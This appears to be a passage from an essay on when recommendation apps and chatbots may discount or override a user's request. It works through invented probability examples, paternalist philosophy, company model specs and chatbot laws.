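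An endorsement that a system influenced can still be evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the person was to give it anyway. Suppose designers initially think there is a 50% chance that Ruth's new viewing serves her interests. The table uses invented figures to compare a neutral feed with one that encourages her to approve of whatever she watches.

| | Neutral feed | Feed that encourages approval |
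|---|---|---|
| Chance she is glad if the viewing serves her interests | 90% | 98% |
| Chance she is glad if it doesn't | 30% | 80% |
| Probability that it serves her interests, if she is glad | 75% | 55% |
| Probability that it doesn't, if she regrets it | 88% | 91% |

With the neutral feed, her approval raises the probability from 50% to 75%. With the other feed, it adds only five points, because she would probably have approved either way. Her regret is strong evidence with both feeds, and slightly stronger with the second, because she reached it despite encouragement to be satisfied. The calculation needs an idea of her interests that doesn't depend on her approval. Designers would also have to estimate the percentages by comparing her with people who used a different feed.

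An intervention's influence on a person's judgement is not by itself a reason to dismiss their later endorsement of it. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified. The treatment may well have changed their judgement, since it was partly meant to restore it. If a patient had signed a self-binding directive, her later approval would also match a record of what she wanted before the episode.

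Ruth rejected the gambling clips before the app changed her view, so her earlier judgement doesn't support her later approval of them. It could support her approval of the lock. If she chose the lock on Monday, asked to lift it on Friday and was glad on Saturday that it had stayed on, her judgements before and after Friday night agree. The app should still record whether it sent her messages praising the lock between Monday and Saturday.

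## Deciding when to discount a statement, and who may decide

Suppose again that Ruth goes back to the settings at one in the morning and asks for more gambling content, reversing Tuesday's request. The app can't confirm whether she is impaired before it picks the next clip, so its designers have to decide how sure to be before setting her request aside.

### How likely impairment has to be

Let p be the probability that the request is impaired, O the harm of dismissing a competent request, and H the harm of following an impaired one. Dismissing the request does an average harm of (1 − p) × O, because it is a mistake only if Ruth is competent. Following it does an average harm of p × H. Dismissing it is therefore better only if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × O, which we can rearrange as:

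p > O / (O + H)

If following an impaired request is as bad as dismissing a competent one, the app should discount a request only when the probability of impairment is above 1/2. If following an impaired request is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 1/3. If it is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/6.

Suppose 10,000 users make requests like Ruth's, and 2% of them, or 200 people, are impaired. A detector correctly flags 90% of the impaired users, or 180 people, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490 people. Only 180 of the 670 flagged users, or 27%, are impaired. The detector classifies about 95% of all users correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because impairment is rare.

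At a 27% chance of impairment, the app should dismiss a flagged request if H is five times O and follow it if H is only twice O. Two companies that agree on every fact about Ruth could therefore treat her differently because they weigh H and O differently. The decision depends just as much on the assumption that 2% of people who make such requests are impaired, which is an invented figure. If 10% were impaired, a flag would mean a 67% chance of impairment, and the app should dismiss the request at either ratio.

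The app can also collect more evidence before it decides. Suppose it asks flagged users how long they have been watching, and 80% of the impaired users and 20% of the others get this badly wrong. Among those who get it wrong, 144 are impaired and 98 are not, so the probability of impairment rises to 60%, and the app might dismiss their requests. Among the rest, the probability falls to 8%, so the app should follow their requests under either threshold.

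The harm from a wrong decision depends on what the person asks for. If Ruth types "I want to stop", an app that wrongly dismisses the request keeps her up against her wishes, while one that wrongly follows it makes her miss some videos. Suppose the first mistake is five times as bad as the second. The threshold is then 5/6, or 83%, so a flag at 27% is far too low to justify dismissal. Requests for less of something will usually deserve this protection, unless they are hard to undo. Someone who panics and asks to delete an account holding ten years of photographs could lose a great deal, so a delay before deletion would be sensible.

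The formula also assumes that dismissing an impaired request prevents all the harm. Xu and colleagues argue that people who can't get emotional support from a restricted chatbot will move to less regulated ones. Ruth could likewise watch the same clips on another app. If switching halves the harm that dismissal prevents, the threshold for H = 5O rises from 17% to 29%, and the 27% flag now falls below it.

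O includes a lost evening's entertainment, but also the chance that a competent adult will resent a company for treating her as unable to decide, and will stop telling it what she wants. Someone who thinks a company should never overrule a competent adult can set O so high that the threshold approaches 100%. The formula can't show that this person is wrong, but it does show that the disagreement is about the size of O.

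### From asking again to overriding

The app has options besides following or dismissing the request. The table lists five, roughly from least to most intrusive. The numbers are invented, on a scale where following an impaired request does 10 points of harm. The last column divides the harm an option does to a competent user by the sum of that harm and the harm it prevents when the user is impaired.

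| Response | What the app does about Ruth's request | Cost if she is competent | Harm prevented if she is impaired | Probability of impairment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again later | Follows it tonight and asks at noon whether to keep it | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| Add a pause | Waits ten minutes before applying it | 0.2 | 2.5 | 7% |
| Leave the signal out of training | Follows it, but doesn't train its models on the request or on tonight's viewing | 0.3 | 2 | 13% |
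| Stop optimising that content | Lets her search for gambling clips but doesn't recommend any | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Override the request | Hides gambling clips even when she searches for them | 4 | 8 | 33% |

With a 27% chance of impairment, every response except overriding passes its threshold, but this shows only that each is better than following the request. On these figures, after subtracting the burden on competent users, the average benefit is about 0.5 points for the pause and about 0.6 for not recommending the clips. The pause does nearly as well and burdens a competent user only a fifth as much. Xu and colleagues recommend that measures be proportionate to the risk and, where possible, reversible. Both criteria favour the pause here. The pause also gives the app new evidence, because Ruth may cancel the request before the ten minutes are up.

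The order is open to dispute. Ruth won't notice tonight if a signal is left out of training, so she might prefer that to waiting ten minutes. But she can see a pause and complain about it.

A system can take on the burden of proof for its recommendations. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose that a system suggest an outing only if the person is likely enough to benefit after accounting for the time and money spent on the journey. Otherwise, the system makes a safer suggestion or none at all. Another version of the rule requires that the person's expected regret, compared with the best alternative, be small enough. They tested both rules on simulated travellers, so they don't know how well a real system could estimate benefit or regret.

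Under their approach, Ruth's app might have to be 70% confident that a gambling clip would leave her better off before recommending it, but could let her search for one without that confidence. Withholding the recommendation doesn't override a stated choice if she has asked for nothing, but it needs more justification if she has asked for more gambling clips, because it then denies her part of what she asked for.

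### Discounting a signal and overriding a person

A company needs less justification to leave a signal out of training than to override a person, because people have a stronger claim to what they ask for than to influence over a model. If Daniel gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that tells him his luck will turn, the company can discard the rating without denying him anything, since he has no particular right to have his approval shape the answers other people receive. As in the GPT-4o case, the company doesn't need to find him impaired to do this.

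A company also does less harm by wrongly leaving out one competent rating than by wrongly overriding Ruth. Thousands of other ratings probably contain much the same information, but Ruth would lose the evening she wanted, and other people's evenings wouldn't make up for that.

A discount can also be partial. Suppose designers initially see a 50% chance that more gambling content would serve Ruth's interests. If she is competent, she has a 90% chance of asking for it if it would serve her interests and a 10% chance if it wouldn't. If she is impaired, she has a 90% chance of asking either way.

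| Probability that she is impaired | Probability that the content serves her interests, once she has asked for it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 27% | 74% |
| 100% | 50% |

A flagged request is weaker evidence than an unflagged one, but still good evidence. A system that gave it no weight would be treating the detector as always right. The app can adjust the weight in small steps, whereas a request to show gambling clips tonight practically has to be granted or refused.

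But in a personal feed, a heavy discount can amount to an override. If the app accepts Ruth's request and then gives it no weight in the ranking, she gets the same feed as if it had refused, and she doesn't know there is anything to object to. So the lower standard should apply only when the app still carries out the request or tells her that it hasn't.

### Protecting people from choices that are not their own

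The table's last row raises the question of whether anyone may override a competent adult for her own good, which we can't settle by building better detectors. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason.

Mill nevertheless allowed some intervention. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him choose. Mill made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents full reflection, which might cover some late-night scrolling.

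The philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this into a general distinction in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft paternalism* permits interference with a choice that harms only the chooser if the choice is substantially non-voluntary. It also permits temporary interference to find out whether the choice is voluntary. *Hard paternalism* permits interference even if the choice is fully voluntary. Feinberg defended only soft paternalism. He also held that a choice must meet a higher standard of voluntariness when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. The threshold formula gives a similar result, because a larger H lowers the probability of impairment needed to intervene.

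Soft paternalism supports the pause in Ruth's case and the question about how long she has been watching, because both help show whether the request is really hers. If she knows the time, expects to be tired and still wants the clips, soft paternalism supports no further intervention. It would also leave Daniel free to gamble if he were a willing addict who understood his losses. Anyone who would still stop him is a hard paternalist, and should argue for hard paternalism openly instead of calling him impaired.

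The danger in soft paternalism is that almost any choice can look less than voluntary. People choose when they are tired, after seeing advertisements, and without knowing everything relevant. If any of these disqualified a choice, a company could interfere as much as a hard paternalist while claiming to respect autonomy. Mill's bridge example suggests a limit, because warning the man removes his ignorance and therefore the justification for holding him back. Likewise, once the app has explained the risks of betting tips to Ruth, her earlier ignorance is no reason to refuse her the tips.

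People can also authorise interference themselves. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should help people to flourish, but acknowledges that this could easily become paternalistic. It distinguishes consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces the goals. It says users should be able to choose between a system that only follows instructions and one that supports their long-term development.

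Ruth's eleven o'clock lock is consented guidance. Her consent would justify closing the app on Friday night even if she were competent and wanted it open, when a finding of impairment could not justify the override. But her consent covers only what she agreed to. A company that inferred from the lock that she also wanted it to hide poker, limit her spending or message her sister would be imposing its own goals.

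### The case against correcting feedback

Correcting feedback for psychological biases can destroy information. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider whether developers should make such corrections. They ask whether the "true" values behind the biases correspond to anything real, much as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden questioned economists' idea of an inner rational agent. They also ask whether a correction might remove something valuable, and whether someone could abuse the power to make corrections by removing feedback they find inconvenient. They leave these questions open and give no example of such abuse.

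Suppose a companion chatbot's users complain that it makes them feel guilty when they leave. The company could classify the complaints as symptoms of unhealthy attachment and exclude them from training. Some of the people complaining might well be unhealthily attached, which would make the exclusion look reasonable, but they would also know the most about the problem.

A company's interests can influence the result even when it acts in good faith, because it chooses the detector, estimates how common impairment is and decides how bad each mistake would be. With a flag at 27%, raising H from twice O to five times O reverses the decision, and nobody can measure those harms precisely. If advertising pays for Ruth's app, the company loses money by honoring "I want to stop" and earns money by honoring "leave it on, I enjoy it." A modest bias in its estimates could lead it to question the first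 request and accept the second. A company worried about lawsuits might have the opposite bias and treat ordinary adults as fragile, because it pays for the harms it fails to prevent but not for the autonomy it takes away.

Outsiders could check whether an app is biased toward more use by comparing how often it dismisses requests that would increase use and requests that would reduce it. If it dismisses 2% of requests for more content and 20% of requests for less, the company should have to explain the difference, particularly since too much use is usually more harmful than too little.

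The detector may also make more errors for some groups than for others. Suppose it treats spelling mistakes as a sign of drinking, and 1,000 of the 10,000 users are writing in a second language. As in the rest of the population, 2% of them are impaired and the detector catches 90% of these, but it wrongly flags 15% of the unimpaired second-language writers, compared with 5% of other unimpaired users.

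| Users | Impaired and flagged | Competent and flagged | Chance that a flagged user is impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 writing in their first language | 162 | 441 | 27% |
| 1,000 writing in a second language | 18 | 147 | 11% |
| All 10,000 | 180 | 588 | 23% |

A flag doesn't pass the 17% threshold for people writing in a second language, though a designer who looked only at the last row would conclude that it does. If the designer relied on that row, the app would dismiss the requests of about one in seven competent people in this group. The designer could use a separate cut-off for them, but the company would then have to infer who they were. That conflicts with another recommendation by Xu and colleagues, that a system infer no more about a person than its response requires. Dropping spelling as a signal would be simpler, even if the detector then missed some people who were drunk.

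Xu and her co-authors object to labels for a related reason. Once a system has labelled someone fragile, overriding her account of what she needs seems justified. They want systems to treat that account as evidence instead of as a symptom, and to let users dispute an assessment and have the dispute change what happens. Yet they also warn that agreement doesn't prove autonomy, because a person under coercion may state her decision firmly and a person who has handed her judgement over to a chatbot may be content. Both points are sound, but the first favours trusting a user's account and the second gives reason to doubt it, and the framework doesn't specify how much evidence should outweigh that account.

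Conitzer and colleagues discuss another way to limit the influence of extreme feedback, which is to use the median rating instead of the average. This doesn't require anyone to judge the people giving the feedback. Suppose three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, so the average is 5 and the median is 6. If the first person reports 0 to drag the score down, the average falls to 4, but the median stays at 6. A median similarly limits the damage from a few impaired ratings. It wouldn't stop a chatbot from learning to flatter only susceptible users, though, because most of the people who received the flattering answers would approve of them.

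### Why following engagement is not neutral

A feed that follows engagement already discounts some of what users say, so designers can't escape these objections by leaving feedback alone and letting people's behaviour determine what they see. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a case from a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation. A Facebook user with health anxiety asked for "less of this" more than 100 times, and Facebook kept showing distressing medical content. The ranking system gave more weight to other signals, and nobody had to find the user impaired first.

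Under the threshold rule, discounting requests for less medical content would need a strong justification, because following a mistaken request would do little harm, while dismissing a competent one could prolong someone's anxiety for months. If designers must justify discounting viewing time, they should also have to justify discounting a hundred explicit requests.

Uğurel and Yabe add that systems which rank by behaviour inherit people's biases, including their habits and weakness for temptation, and may amplify them through feedback loops. If Ruth watches gambling clips because the app offers them, and the app offers more because she watches, her record increasingly reflects what the app showed her earlier. Conitzer and colleagues similarly argue that, for chatbots, combining many people's ratings in a single reward model already determines whose preferences prevail when they conflict,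 without anyone examining how.

The worry about abuse applies to uncorrected feedback as well as to corrections, because a company that profits from viewing time has an interest in calling it the user's choice. Publishing the weights and the reasons for them would help critics in both cases.

### What chatbot developers have committed to

*Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is used in their training. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage heavy use or reliance on itself unless this is in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to the standard of idealised choice. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

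The case is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. Her statement settles the matter if she has made one. Otherwise Claude has to judge, and Anthropic doesn't specify how confident it must be.

Other passages limit that judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, to avoid moralising, and not to assume too much about what someone "really" wants. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. By analogy, if Daniel asks a chatbot about depositing another £200, it should tell him plainly that his losses don't improve his odds, but the decision would remain his. Businesses that build products on Claude have more power over users in one respect, because they can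 stop users from changing some of its behaviour, such as the language it answers in, for ordinary commercial reasons and without suggesting that the users are impaired.

OpenAI's equivalent document ranks instructions by their source. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers can override defaults but not hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm, illegality and the ranking of instructions itself. The model can adjust its tone or style based on hints in the conversation, but it should depart from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI therefore gives explicit statements more authority than inferred preferences.

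OpenAI justifies this by appealing to autonomy. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. For example, OpenAI says that a model asked to help with a business plan for a tobacco company should help without first demanding an ethical justification.

OpenAI also states that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To apply that standard, somebody still has to decide which of Daniel's hours with a chatbot did him good. The framework also includes the company's interests, since one of the three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

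OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs. This approach judges a group rather than a particular choice, which is cruder than the legal test of capacity but easier to apply. Xu and colleagues oppose most group labels but accept age as a reason for more protection. They argue that the main risk to minors is learning what to expect of a relationship from thousands of ordinary conversations, and that this may not be visible in any single conversation.

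Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents. The documents are also the companies' own policies, so a user who thinks Claude or ChatGPT has wrongly second-guessed her can't rely on them as she could on a statute.

### Whose choices the law allows companies to set aside

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, as two prominent lawsuits over the deaths of young users were drawing attention to the products. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, found that both laws rely on disclosure, crisis intervention and the protection of minors. Disclosure doesn't override anyone's choice, since an adult who learns that she is talking to a machine can keep talking to it. Crisis intervention and protections for minors may require the company to do something the user doesn't want at the time.

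Xin and colleagues report that existing law and bargaining with the industry limited how far either state would go in addressing emotional addiction or intervening more deeply for all users. An adult who is attached to a chatbot but isn't in crisis is therefore mostly left to make her own choices within the company's design. The researchers think this approach relies too heavily on the idea of a rational user who can protect herself once she has the facts. They recommend measures such as protective friction, which would include a pause like the one in Ruth's settings.

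European law stops platforms from overriding some of their users' choices. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, explain how their recommendations work, and give people accessible ways to change them. A Dutch court applied these rules to Meta, which had been switching users back from the feed they had chosen. The court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to find and to keep it in place, so Meta couldn't treat a user's continued scrolling as a reason to undo her setting.

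That protects Ruth if she chooses a feed without profiling. It less clearly protects a request for less gambling content, which concerns the subject of the videos. A model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute would go further by requiring platforms to take all reasonable steps to make their output consistent with the preferences users express. Even this wouldn't settle whether Ruth's request from Tuesday afternoon or her request from one in the morning should prevail.

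Until a law settles that, the company decides by default, but it needn't decide everything alone. Independent researchers could check the factual claim that 27% of flagged users are impaired. If they assessed 200 flagged users, they should find about 54 who were impaired. If they found only 20, the true figure would be nearer 10%, and the detector would fall short of even the 17% threshold.

Ruth should be the main judge of how bad each mistake would be. On a calm afternoon, the app could ask her whether it should follow a late-night request for more gambling content at once, wait until morning, or check with her first. Her answer would set the balance between O and H without requiring her to think about probabilities, and she could change it from the following day. If she has never answered, the app could ask her again at noon, since that option requires the least confidence that anything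 is wrong with her.
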